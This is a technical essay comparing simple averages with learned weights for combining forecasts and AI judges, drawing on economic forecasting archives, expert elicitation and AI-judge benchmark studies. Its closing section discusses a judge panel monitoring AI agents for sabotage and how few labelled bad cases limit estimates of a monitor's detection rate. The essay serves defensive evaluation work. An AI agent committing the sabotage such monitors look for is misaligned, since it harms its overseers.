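Archives of old forecasts show how often learned weights have helped in practice. Because the outcomes are known, a researcher can fit weights on the earlier part of an archive, apply them to the later part, and compare the errors with those of a simple average.

Most studies move through the archive one date at a time and refit the weights at each one, using only data up to that date. In *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?* (Stock and Watson, 2003), for example, a forecast dated to the end of 2000 uses only data up to the end of 2000. Economists call this a pseudo out-of-sample test.

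The test is "pseudo" because the researcher already knows the outcomes when choosing the forecasts, the period and the weighting method. A live system such as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub avoids this by collecting forecasts before the outcomes are known. The test may also use better data than forecasters had at the time. Stock and Watson used revised figures for economic output, whereas a forecaster in 2000 had only preliminary ones.

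An archive also records only one course of events. Ten years of quarterly figures give 40 outcomes and perhaps a single recession, so a method can score best because it suited that recession. Forecasters usually didn't know that their records would be used to weight them, so archives can't show whether they would have tried to game the weights if they had known.

### Leading indicators and the naming of the puzzle

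Stock and Watson made a separate forecast of US growth from each of 37 economic indicators, such as interest rates, stock prices and housing starts. They combined the forecasts using the mean, the median, and weights inversely proportional to each indicator's past squared error. The weights used errors from 1982 onward and discounted them by 5% per quarter, so a ten-year-old error counted about 13% as much as the latest.

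The table gives results for 1999 to 2002. Each figure is a forecast's mean squared error divided by that of a benchmark, which predicts growth from its own past. A figure below 1 means the forecast was more accurate than the benchmark.

| Forecast | Indicators used | Mean | Median | Weighted by record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 2 quarters ahead | all | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GDP, 2 quarters ahead | all but money supply | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
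| GDP, 4 quarters ahead | all | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| GDP, 4 quarters ahead | all but money supply | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Industrial production, 2 quarters ahead | all | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Industrial production, 2 quarters ahead | all but money supply | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Industrial production, 4 quarters ahead | all | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Industrial production, 4 quarters ahead | all but money supply | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

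The mean beat the learned weights in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the eighth. Dropping the money-supply indicators, which had been unreliable for years, lowered 11 of the 12 figures and left the twelfth unchanged. Removing sources with a long history of failure therefore worked better here than fine-tuning every source's weight to its record.

Some indicators did far better than any combination. The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates cut the error of the four-quarter GDP forecast by more than a third, but it had given no early signal of the 1990 recession. Housing starts had fallen sharply around that recession, then stayed strong through 2000, when a warning would have been useful. A forecaster in 1999 who relied on the indicators' past performance would have had little reason to pick the ones that went on to do well.

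These differences are small, and the test period contains only 13 two-quarter forecasts and 11 four-quarter forecasts, which cover overlapping periods. Stock and Watson reported no standard errors, because nobody had worked out how to calculate them for their case, and they warned against strong conclusions.

The results of Stock and Watson's larger study, *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004), are harder to attribute to one unusual recession. The study used quarterly data for 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average did worse than a benchmark based on past growth alone. Combinations often beat the benchmark, and the most successful ones, including the mean, responded least to recent performance. Stock and Watson called this repeated success of simple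 combinations over adaptive ones the "forecast combination puzzle".

### Estimation error or a changing economy?

Smith and Wallis argue that simple averages often beat fitted weights because of errors in estimating the weights, and they support this with a simulation and a new analysis of the data on the 2001 recession. Stock and Watson, by contrast, found their seven-country results hard to explain with a theory in which the forecasters' relative accuracy stays constant.

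Smith and Wallis simulate a series in which each value depends on the previous two, then combine two forecasts of it. One forecast uses only the latest value and the other uses only the value before it. When equal weights are best, fitting the weights increases the mean squared error by about the average squared gap between the fitted-weight and equal-weight forecasts. If the fitted weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the original forecasts differ by one percentage point, the combined forecasts differ by 0.1 points, which adds only 0.01 to the squared error. Smith and Wallis describe the effect as "not large", but sufficient to explain the puzzle.

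This explains why the simple average wins narrowly among forecasts of similar quality. Wallis (2011) notes in *Combining Forecasts – Forty Years Later* that competing forecasts often do have similar error variances.

Estimation error explains the 2001 results less well. The weights in that study ignored covariances, which should have kept their estimation error low. Forecasts using the learned weights still had up to 4% more error than the simple mean, so changes in the indicators' usefulness probably contributed.

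More data reduces estimation error but does not make an old record relevant again. An evaluator whose judges are stable can label more items to reduce that error, but a longer record may make the weights worse if the judges or the tasks keep changing.

### The European Central Bank's survey

The European Central Bank (ECB) collects forecasts for the euro area every quarter from more than a hundred forecasters. In *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters*, Kenny, Genre and colleagues (2010) tested whether any other method of combining these forecasts beats a simple average. They tried trimmed means, weights based on past performance, regression weights, Bayesian shrinkage, and combinations based on principal components (the main patterns in how the forecasts vary together).

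Few of these methods beat the simple average for GDP growth or unemployment, but more did for inflation. Anyone who tries many methods on one archive should expect some to win by luck. If ten useless methods each had an independent 5% chance of looking like an improvement, at least one would do so about 40% of the time. Kenny and colleagues corrected for this problem, called data snooping, and tested a procedure that chose among the methods in real time. The gain for inflation still appeared significant.

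The journal version by Timmermann, Genre and colleagues qualifies the inflation result. According to Qian and colleagues, the improvement over the simple average becomes unclear once the test period includes the financial crisis. The survey is therefore modest evidence for learned weights on one variable, inflation, in calm conditions.

The survey is a hard case for fitted weights because it has many forecasters and few outcomes. It began in 1999 and had run fewer than 50 quarterly rounds by 2010. With more forecasters than outcomes, an unrestricted regression can find infinitely many sets of weights that fit the past perfectly, and that fit gives little indication of which set will predict well in future.

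*Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* reports that fitted weights can still work on this survey if they are all positive and add up to one. These limits prevent the regression from giving two similar forecasters huge weights of opposite sign. They have much the same effect as shrinkage, and the combined forecasts performed well on later data even when there were many forecasters.

### Sharing weights across many tasks

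Another way to cope with a short record is to borrow evidence from related tasks. The ECB survey covers several economic variables at several horizons, and a forecaster who is good at predicting growth may also be good at predicting unemployment. Thompson, Qian and Vasnev (2022), in *Flexible global forecast combinations*, therefore fit the weights for all tasks together. In its basic form, without extra shrinkage, their method chooses weights *w*<sub>k</sub> for each task *k* to minimise

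the sum over tasks of [error variance of task *k*'s combination + γ × (squared distance between *w*<sub>k</sub> and the average weights)]

With γ = 0, the weights for each task are fitted separately. As γ grows, the weights for all tasks move towards the same values. Thompson and colleagues choose γ from the data. On simulated data and on the ECB survey, the most accurate combinations usually lay between fully separate and fully shared weights.

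A panel of AI judges might assess coding, essays and medical advice. A judge's record on essays is some evidence of how accurate it will be on medical advice, but weaker evidence than a record on medical advice would be.

Sharing information across series worked on a much larger scale in M4, a 2018 forecasting competition, where the top three methods all did it. The runner-up, by Montero-Manso and colleagues, combined forecasts from a handful of standard statistical models. It chose the weights for each series using gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees. Training on thousands of series provided enough data to learn these weights, which a single series could not have done.

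Simple combinations also did well in M4. According to Wang and colleagues, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall for point forecasts. These entries and the runner-up combined different sets of models, so their ranks don't isolate the effect of the weights.

Thompson and colleagues point out that the runner-up's approach wouldn't work on the ECB survey, which has many forecasters and few tasks. A typical panel of AI judges looks more like M4 in that respect, because it has few judges and may have thousands of labelled items.

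### Cooke's test questions for experts

It usually takes years of economic forecasts to show which forecasters are good. Roger Cooke's classical model, which risk analysts use in fields such as nuclear safety, tests the experts at the start. Each expert answers calibration questions from their own field, often about ten, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The analyst scores these answers and uses the scores to weight the experts' answers to the questions of interest.

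For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values create four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares *p*<sub>i</sub> and the observed shares *s*<sub>i</sub>. The mismatch between them is

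*I* = Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> ln(*s*<sub>i</sub> / *p*<sub>i</sub>)

For *N* questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*NI*. This is approximately the chance that a well-calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by luck.

| True answers in each range, out of 10 | Outside the expert's 5–95% interval | Calibration score |
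|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.002 |

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide intervals, so the model also computes an information score, which is higher when the intervals are narrow. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst can choose the cut-off that gives the weighted combination the best score on the calibration questions.

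Suppose the expert with no misses has an information score of 1, and the expert with four misses has narrower intervals and a score of 2. Multiplying each expert's calibration score by their information score gives 0.55 and 0.20, so their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The expert with six misses would get almost no weight even with much narrower intervals. This method penalizes misses far more steeply than inverse-error weights normally do, and in many panels it leaves only a few experts with real influence.

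In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that the evidence for performance weights came mainly from scoring them on the same questions used to set them. When he held out some questions, refitted the weights on the rest and tested them on the held-out questions, the weights no longer consistently beat equal weights.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights because it gives experts more weight on the questions they missed. For the expert with four misses out of ten, removing a missed question raises the calibration score on the other nine from 0.10 to 0.27, while removing a question the expert got right lowers it to 0.06. The bias shrinks with more calibration questions because each one then affects the score less.

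Later studies held out larger groups of questions. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared equal weights and performance weights on 33 studies, fitting the performance weights on 80% of the calibration questions and testing both methods on the rest. Performance weights scored higher on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. Their calibration on the held-out questions was only about three quarters that of equal weights, but they scored higher overall because their combined distributions were about twice as informative. An analyst who mainly wants to avoid overconfident intervals could therefore prefer equal weights.

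Point predictions avoid this trade-off between calibration and narrowness. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi used data from 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They combined the experts' probability distributions and used the median of the result as the prediction. Weighting experts by performance gave better predictions than weighting them equally, and both methods did better than combining only the experts' medians.

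Combining experts' distributions can help even without learned weights because it uses each expert's uncertainty. Suppose one expert is almost certain that a quantity is 10, and another spreads their probability evenly from 0 to 1,000. The average of their medians is 255, but the median of their equally weighted distributions is about 10. This helps if the confident expert is usually right, but if that expert is overconfident, the combined prediction has the same error, and performance weights are needed to reduce it.

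### Geopolitical tournaments and contribution weights

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which thousands of people gave probabilities for political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gave more weight to forecasters with better records and to more recent forecasts, then moved the weighted average towards 0 or 1. It also put its best performers into small teams, whose members continued to outperform the others in later years, so differences in skill were stable enough to be worth learning.

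The reason for moving the average further from the middle also applies to numerical forecasts. Each forecaster has both shared and private information, and averaging dilutes only the private information. Wallis sets out the calculation. If four forecasters each combine a shared signal with a private one, and all five signals have independent errors of variance 1, each forecaster has an error variance of 0.50. The simple average has an error variance of 0.31, and the best combination of all five signals has 0.20.

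Changing the four weights cannot close this gap, because the forecasters are equally good and equal weights are already the best that add up to 1. The remedy is to multiply the average by 1.6 and subtract 0.6 times the shared signal. Wallis reports that Crowe (2010) estimated a correction of this kind from forecasts of economic growth in 38 countries for 1989 to 2006. Applied to 2007 and 2008, it could have reduced the root mean squared error by about 5%. Some of the gain available from forecasters' records may thus come from correcting the average rather than reweighting the forecasts.

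Past accuracy is also a limited basis for weights because an accurate forecaster may only repeat what the rest of the group already predicts. David Budescu and Eva Chen therefore proposed weighting people by their contribution. Each person's contribution is the difference between the group's scores with and without them, averaged over past events. Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

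The following example uses squared error, so a positive contribution means that including the person lowers the group's error. Both events happened.

| Forecaster | Event 1 | Event 2 | Own error | Group error without them | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.130 | 0.106 | −0.001 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.130 | 0.106 | −0.001 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.145 | 0.130 | +0.023 |

The average of all three forecasters has an error of 0.107. C is the least accurate but the only one with a positive contribution, because it does well on the event where A and B do badly. Weights based on accuracy would favour A and B.

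In the example's very small group, A and B each look slightly harmful because the other supplies the same information. Dropping both leaves only C, whose error of 0.145 is worse than the plain mean's. Dropping only one lowers the error to 0.106. Removing a few duplicates is unlikely to do this much damage in a large crowd, but it could in a panel of AI judges from the same family. An evaluator could guard against this by removing one judge at a time and recalculating the contributions after each removal.

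Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events. Contribution weights beat both the unweighted mean and weights based on each person's own accuracy. Budescu and Chen also found an advantage on data from the ECB survey, where many other methods had struggled to beat the average. The method had more room to improve on the unweighted mean in the online crowd, which was large and of mixed quality, than it would in a small panel of carefully selected experts.

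### How weak tests can sustain the puzzle

Many papers find no statistically significant difference between a simple average and fitted weights, and so conclude that the average is just as good. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual tests often could not have detected a difference.

They used the same kind of simulated series as Smith and Wallis, but varied the best weight. They used half of each series to estimate the forecasting models and the weights, and the other half to evaluate the combinations. Equal weights were clearly wrong when the best weight on one forecast was 0.25, yet the test for equal weights rejected them less than half the time at every sample size under 1,000 observations. Most economic archives are much shorter than that, since 1,000 quarterly observations would take 250 years to collect.

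The test is weak partly because the error curve is flat near its lowest point. Moving a weight slightly away from the optimum hardly changes the combined error, while the errors in the individual forecasts still vary a great deal. Frazier and colleagues show that the test statistic therefore doesn't follow the normal distribution that researchers usually assume, so a test using the usual critical values rejects the simple average too rarely. When the fixed weights were the best ones, a test that should have wrongly rejected them up to 5% of the time almost never did.

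They trace the puzzle to the usual two-step procedure, in which researchers fit each forecasting model first and then the weights. Estimating everything together, where feasible, removes the puzzle in their simulations and in an example with daily stock returns. Evaluators of AI judges can rarely do this because they seldom train the judges themselves.

The number of test items matters for AI judges too, because an evaluator can have enough labels to benefit from learned weights long before having enough to show that they help. Suppose two judges have uncorrelated, normally distributed errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. Fitted weights then match equal ones at about 23 labelled items, but even the best weights would reduce the panel's error variance by only 4%. An evaluator who knew those weights exactly would still need about 770 separate test items to have an 80% chance of detecting the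 improvement at the usual 5% level.

A finding of "no significant difference" in a short archive is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good, but it doesn't imply that learned weights would have won with more data. In the study of the 2001 recession, the simple average had the lower measured error, and weak tests cannot explain why the difference was in that direction. Smith and Wallis also argue that the gains at stake are too small to matter in practice, which is reasonable when the forecasts are about equally good. However, the simulations by Frazier and colleagues show that the same tests can miss larger differences.

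### Where learned weights won

Fitted weights have sometimes beaten simple averages. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five ways of estimating weights, and two of them gave more accurate forecasts than the unweighted average. Qian and colleagues also suspect that researchers draw less attention to the simple average when it does badly, which could make its published record look better than it is.

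Learned weights did best when researchers had a lot of evidence for each weight. M4 had thousands of series, and Cooke's method used questions chosen to test the experts. When evidence was scarce, limits on the weights helped make up for it, as in the ECB survey, where the successful regression weights had to be positive and add up to one. A panel with a few judges and several hundred relevant labels is much better suited to learned weights than a survey with a hundred forecasters and 50 outcomes.

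The differences between sources also had to last. In the geopolitical tournament, the best forecasters stayed ahead in later years, whereas the best leading indicators changed from one recession to the next. But changing performance doesn't always favour equal weights. Central Banking's *Weighting models by performance is better than taking simple averages, researchers say* reports that Hubrich and Skudelny, in their work on euro area inflation, recommended performance-based weights because performance varied considerably over time. Such weights can help if a model's good or bad spell lasts long enough to show up in its record and continues afterwards. If the spell is over by the time the weights reflect it, they favour the wrong model.

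Learned weights could improve more on equal weights where nobody had already removed the weak sources. Stock and Watson had selected promising versions of their forecasting models before combining them, and professional forecasters discard their own bad models before answering a survey. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, recommends starting with equal weights and using different ones when the forecaster has good knowledge of the field or of which method should be most accurate. For AI judges, the most direct way to get that knowledge is to test them on a labelled set.

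## Experiments with AI judges weighted from human labels

To test weights for AI judges, an evaluator has every judge give a verdict on every item in a benchmark with known answers. The evaluator then fits the weights on one part of the benchmark and measures the combined verdict's error on the rest. Researchers run the same test on old forecasts, but a benchmark can supply hundreds or thousands of outcomes at once.

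The two parts have to be separate because judges look better on the items used to choose them. Suppose seven judges all have a true accuracy of 70% and err independently. On a set of 20 items, the top scorer will get about 83% right on average, but it will still average only 70% on new items. Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the same way.

Near-duplicates can also leak answers from one part of the data to the other. In many benchmarks, judges see the same pair of responses in both orders, so both copies must stay in the same part. Researchers also repeat the split many times and average the results, since a single split can give an unusually good result by chance.

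### Dividing a label budget

Fitting the weights takes only some of the labels needed. For moderate budgets, Zhu and colleagues suggest splitting the labels 1:2:1, so 400 labels would give 100 for ordering the judges, 200 for fitting the weights and 100 for choosing among the fitted combinations. In their experiments, they also hold back a further block of labels to test the final choice.

The block of labels for picking a winner has to be larger when there are more candidates, because one of them may do well by luck. The theoretical limit on the loss from picking a lucky candidate grows with √(log(number of candidates) / number of labels). With 100 labels, doubling the candidates from 21 to 42 raises this quantity from 0.174 to 0.193. With 42 candidates and 300 labels, it falls to 0.112. An evaluator can therefore try a few more methods without needing many more labels, but a handful of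 labeled items is too few to choose between them.

The exact split of the labels made little difference. With 500 labels on LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which response follows an instruction, four splits gave errors between 0.186 and 0.188.

When Zhu and colleagues gave the selection procedure only 64 labels in total, it had higher error on all four of their benchmarks than a method fixed in advance for each type of task. With 16 labels, both approaches did worse on two of the benchmarks than ignoring the judges and assigning every response a 50% chance of being the better one.

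### From a plain mean to a table of every verdict pattern

Zhu and colleagues compare methods ranging from the plain mean to the most flexible, a table of verdict patterns. If judges A and B vote pass and C votes fail, the table shows how often items with exactly that pattern deserved to pass.

Flexibility is expensive because the number of patterns multiplies with each judge. An eighth pass-or-fail judge adds one weight to a regression but raises the number of patterns from 128 to 256. With *K* judges, *M* possible patterns and *n* fitting labels, the estimation costs grow roughly as follows:

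- weighted combination: √(*K* / *n*)
- full table: *M* log(*M*) / *n*

These expressions omit constant factors, and the first is a cautious general bound, so they show how the estimation errors grow but not which is larger at a given *n*. The table's error falls faster as labels accumulate but starts much higher. When a new item shows a pattern that never occurred in the fitting block, the table can only use the overall average.

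The seven judges were six small open models and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The benchmarks were LLMBar, RewardBench (pairs of responses where the better one is known), Arena100K (people's preferences between chatbot answers) and SummEval (summaries that people scored for coherence). Each benchmark had four to six sizes of fitting block, from 20 to 800 labels, for 20 comparisons in all.

The simpler methods had a lower average error than the table in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and in 11 of those 16 the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The table had a lower average error in the other four, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance. The table was also more accurate with fewer judges. On SummEval, its error was 0.045 with a selected few judges and 0.059 with all seven.

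However, the "simpler methods" in this result include regression with fitted weights, so the 16 wins are evidence against very flexible ways of combining the judges but don't show whether the judges should be weighted equally.

### The plain mean against fitted weights

A separate comparison in the same study answers that question more directly. The table below gives the mean squared error for each method with all seven judges and the largest fitting block. On the three benchmarks of paired responses, always answering "50%" would score 0.25.

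| Method | RewardBench | LLMBar | SummEval | Arena100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, calibrated | 0.022 | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.231 |
| One reliability figure per judge | 0.021 | 0.195 | 0.050 | 0.229 |
| Ridge regression | 0.023 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.231 |
| Logistic regression | 0.021 | 0.181 | 0.059 | 0.228 |
| Table of all patterns | 0.028 | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.245 |

"Calibrated" means the evaluator uses the labels to convert the panel's average into a probability or score that matches the human verdicts. The calibrated plain mean therefore uses labels too, but it still gives every judge the same weight.

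Equal and fitted weights performed nearly the same on RewardBench and Arena100K. On SummEval, ridge regression (which penalises large weights) reduced the error by about 9%. Logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no outcomes better than graded scores, did worse than the mean there.

LLMBar is the exception. The plain mean scored 0.245, hardly better than answering "50%" every time, while logistic regression scored 0.181. The best single judge scored 0.219, so averaging it with the other six lost most of its advantage over always answering "50%". A likely reason is that the panel combined one strong judge with several weak ones, like the panel with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 in the theory section. Adding DeepSeek to the other six judges lowered the error of a table-based panel from 0.226 to 0.204 on LLMBar, but made almost no difference on RewardBench and SummEval.

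When the judges are this unequal, a small number of fitting labels is enough to help. On LLMBar, the selected simple method had an error of 0.221 with 20 labels for fitting, 100 for ordering the judges, and 100 for selecting the method. With 300 fitting labels, the error fell to 0.183.

The results fit the break-even theory well. Fitted weights gained little or nothing on two benchmarks and a great deal on one, and the largest loss from using equal weights was far bigger than the largest loss from using sensible fitted weights. The judges in a panel of several frontier models might be more evenly matched than these, which would bring the results for equal and fitted weights closer together, as on RewardBench and Arena100K.

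### When only the full table works

The table can improve on weights only when the meaning of one judge's vote depends on how the others vote. In an extreme case with two judges, an item deserves to pass exactly when they disagree. Neither judge's vote is informative alone, and no pair of weights can capture the rule, but a table with four entries captures it perfectly.

Zhu and colleagues built an artificial dataset of this kind in which the correct verdict depended on six judges together. With 16 fitting labels, 77% of test items had a pattern that was missing from the table, and the table's error was 0.224. With 512 labels, no test item had a missing pattern, and the error fell to 0.061. With 256 labels, the best simple method's error was 0.123 higher than the table's.

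Real judges showed no sign of such interactions. On the four benchmarks, adding regression terms for pairs of judges never reduced the error noticeably and sometimes raised it slightly. An evaluator with a few hundred labels can therefore start with the mean and one or two regularised regressions, and consider a table only if its error is clearly lower on separate labels.

### Whether to keep the weak judges

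An evaluator could remove weak judges instead of giving them small weights. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared the two approaches on much larger panels of 38 to 174 judges. Many of the judges were reward models, which are trained to score responses. Li fitted the weights on a random half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits.

The weights are a Bayesian version of the log-odds weights for votes. If a judge got *c* of *n* labelled items right, its weight is

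log((*c* + 1) / (*n* − *c* + 1))

A judge with ten correct answers out of ten gets a weight of log(11), or 2.4, instead of the infinite weight that the plain log-odds formula would give. A judge with eight out of ten gets 1.1, compared with 1.4 under the plain formula, and a judge with no record gets zero. Adding one to each judge's counts of correct and incorrect answers mildly shrinks the weights toward zero, and this effect fades as the record grows.

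The next table shows results before calibration. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer), so lower is better. Always answering "50%" scores 0.693.

| Method | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench log loss | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.4% | 0.568 | 90.2% | 0.348 |
| Bayesian weights, all judges | 73.9% | 1.224 | 93.6% | 0.411 |
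| Bayesian weights, top five | 79.3% | 0.589 | 95.9% | 0.214 |

Learned weights raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points over a majority vote on both benchmarks, and keeping only the five best judges raised it further. But with all judges included, the learned weights gave worse probabilities than the majority vote. The formula treats dozens of judges as independent, so when they share a mistake, it assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer.

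Li then calibrated the probabilities with a three-parameter curve fitted to the labels. The ranking reversed, and the full panel now had a lower log loss than the top five.

| Benchmark | Judges | Equal votes, all judges | Bayesian weights, all judges | Bayesian weights, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
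| LLMBar | 53 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Weak judges might help here by improving the panel's probability estimates. Suppose judge A has accuracy 0.9, judge B has accuracy 0.6, they err independently, and half of all items deserve to pass. If A votes to pass an item, there is a 90% chance that it deserves to pass. That chance rises to 93% if B agrees and falls to 86% if B disagrees. B never changes the verdict, so accuracy stays at 90%, but the log loss falls from 0.325 to 0.318 because the panel is less confident on the items where it is more often wrong.

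A judge that is usually wrong can help in the same way if a negative weight reverses its votes. If the evaluator knew exactly how the judges behaved, adding a judge could never make the best possible probabilities worse, but this isn't guaranteed when the weights are estimated.

### Are the near-zero losses real?

The calibrated losses are suspiciously low. When a verdict is wrong, the panel gave the correct answer a probability of 50% or less, so the log loss for that verdict is at least 0.693. With an average loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench, at most 2.3% of verdicts can be wrong. But the benchmark's original judges were 54% to 84% accurate, and the best small panel reached about 80% before calibration.

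Calibration only converts one number per item into another, so it can't supply the missing knowledge. Even so, it raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%. It left the ranking of the items almost unchanged, so it must have worked mainly by moving the cut-off between the two answers. That can correct every error only if all the correct answers lie on the same side of the cut-off.

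The most likely explanation is that nearly every correct answer in the data has the same label. Suppose the better response is always labeled "1". The share of judges voting for "1" might range from 20% to 95% across items, so a majority vote would get some of them wrong. A calibrator that learns to answer "1" whenever the share is above 10% would get them all right without distinguishing better responses from worse ones.

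Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. Two flexible calibrators had a loss of exactly 0.001 on all four benchmarks, the lowest possible when probabilities can't exceed 99.9%. Li attributes this to memorising the calibration labels, but that would not produce perfect answers on separate test items unless those items had the same answer. A check with random labels gave the expected loss of about 0.70, but random labels also remove any constant coding, so the check could not have detected the problem.

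Zhu and colleagues report a log loss of 0.557 on LLMBar for their selected method, compared with 0.012 in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*. The higher figure is probably more realistic, because Zhu and colleagues include every pair in both orders, so the first answer is correct half the time. The two studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain a 46-fold gap.

If the coding is constant, the calibrated comparison is little help in deciding whether to keep weak judges, because the remaining loss mostly reflects how far the calibrator can move towards always giving the same answer. Constant coding would also undermine the finding that about 30 labels are enough for calibration. The accuracies before calibration would still be valid, and they are higher for learned weights than for a majority vote, and for a few good judges than for the full panel. An easy way to repeat the test properly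 is to swap the two responses in a random half of the pairs, along with the votes and labels, and fit everything again.

### Weights that change from item to item

A judge that is reliable on short answers may be unreliable on long ones. Jury-on-Demand, a system built at the bank Wells Fargo, therefore predicts each judge's reliability separately for every item (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Who Judges the Judge?*).

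The predictions use the text's length, its readability, the number of names and numbers in it, and its topic as measured by embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). To create training labels, the system rescales the human and judge scores to run from 0 to 1, then labels a judge's score "good" if it falls within a set tolerance of the human score and "bad" otherwise. A separate gradient-boosted tree model for each judge learns to predict the probability of a good score.

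For each new item, the system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights them in proportion to that reliability. If three selected judges have predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave long answers the top mark even when the source text didn't support them, and the system rarely selected it for such answers.

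Li and colleagues tested the system with ten judges on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents. The table shows Kendall's tau, which measures how well the panel's ranking of items matches the human ranking (1 is a perfect match). The two fixed-weight columns use the same weights for every item, either from a regression or from each judge's own tau.

| Task | Jury-on-Demand | Plain average | Fixed weights, regression | Fixed weights, judge's tau |
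|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: completeness | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Summaries: support in source | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Answers: completeness | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Answers: support in source | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Answers: relevance | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Jury-on-Demand beat the plain average on five of the six tasks. Li and colleagues write that it came first on all six, but in their own figures it came last at judging whether the source supports a summary. Among the fixed learned weights, regression beat the plain average on four tasks and lost on two, while weights based on each judge's tau beat it on three and lost on three.

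The measure may explain some of these differences. The labels for the support and completeness of answers have at most three levels, so many items share a label. Ranking one such item above another lowers a panel's score under the common tau-b version of the measure. Unequal weights on ten judges produce many more distinct scores than a plain average does, so they break more of these ties.

The largest gain, on the completeness of answers, also needs caution because the labels were artificial. Li and colleagues removed sentences from reference answers and gave the shortened versions lower scores. The system uses the length of each answer as an input, so it could learn to give more weight to harsh judges on short answers and to lenient ones on long answers. It would then match these labels well without identifying which judges can recognise a missing fact. On the completeness of summaries,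 the system did much better than the plain average on a dataset with shortened texts (0.72 against 0.60) but slightly worse on Reddit summaries scored by people (0.38 against 0.40).

Predicting reliability item by item is also more likely to overfit than learning ten fixed weights. Each judge needs its own model with dozens of features, and the evaluator has to choose a tolerance for each judge and a jury size. Even three possible tolerances per judge and eight jury sizes give more than 470,000 combinations. The reported results come from a separate test set, so this search does not bias them, but that test covers only items like those in the training data. The models could also recognise individual datasets from their topics, and they transferred only partly to new domains.

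The method therefore needs a lot of labels. The combined datasets had roughly 4,000 to 9,000 items per task, with 60% used for training and 20% for choosing the settings. An evaluator with a few hundred labels would do better to estimate one weight per judge.

### The shortage of labels for rare failures

A large labelled set can still contain very little evidence about the cases that matter most. Suppose a panel monitors AI agents for sabotage and 1% of cases are bad. A random sample of 1,000 labelled cases then contains about ten bad ones. If a judge catches eight of them, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a standard error of

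√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Reducing the standard error to 4 points would take 100 bad cases, or 10,000 labels.

Ten bad cases are also too few to compare judges well. If one judge catches 80% of bad cases and another catches 60%, and their misses are independent, the worse judge will catch at least as many of the ten as the better one about 22% of the time. Dividing the labels makes the comparison harder, because under the 1:2:1 rule the fitting block would contain about five bad cases, and the block for picking a winner would have an 8% chance of containing none.

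Weights based on overall accuracy can be badly wrong even with unlimited labels. If 1% of cases are bad, a judge that passes everything is right 99% of the time and gets a log-odds weight of 4.6. A judge that catches 80% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones is right 94.9% of the time and gets a weight of 2.9, so the first judge, which catches no bad cases, would outvote it.

The evaluator should instead estimate detection and false-alarm rates separately. A flag from the useful judge multiplies the odds that a case is bad by 0.80/0.05, or 16. This raises a 1% probability to about 14%, which is enough to justify a human check but not an automatic penalty. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. The judge that passes everything has a factor of 1, so its vote correctly has no effect.

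With only ten bad cases, the evaluator can estimate the factor for a flag fairly well but knows little about how much reassurance a pass provides. As the detection rate goes from one standard error below its estimate to one above, the factor for a flag rises only from about 13 to 19, while the factor for a pass falls from 0.34 to 0.08, a fourfold difference.

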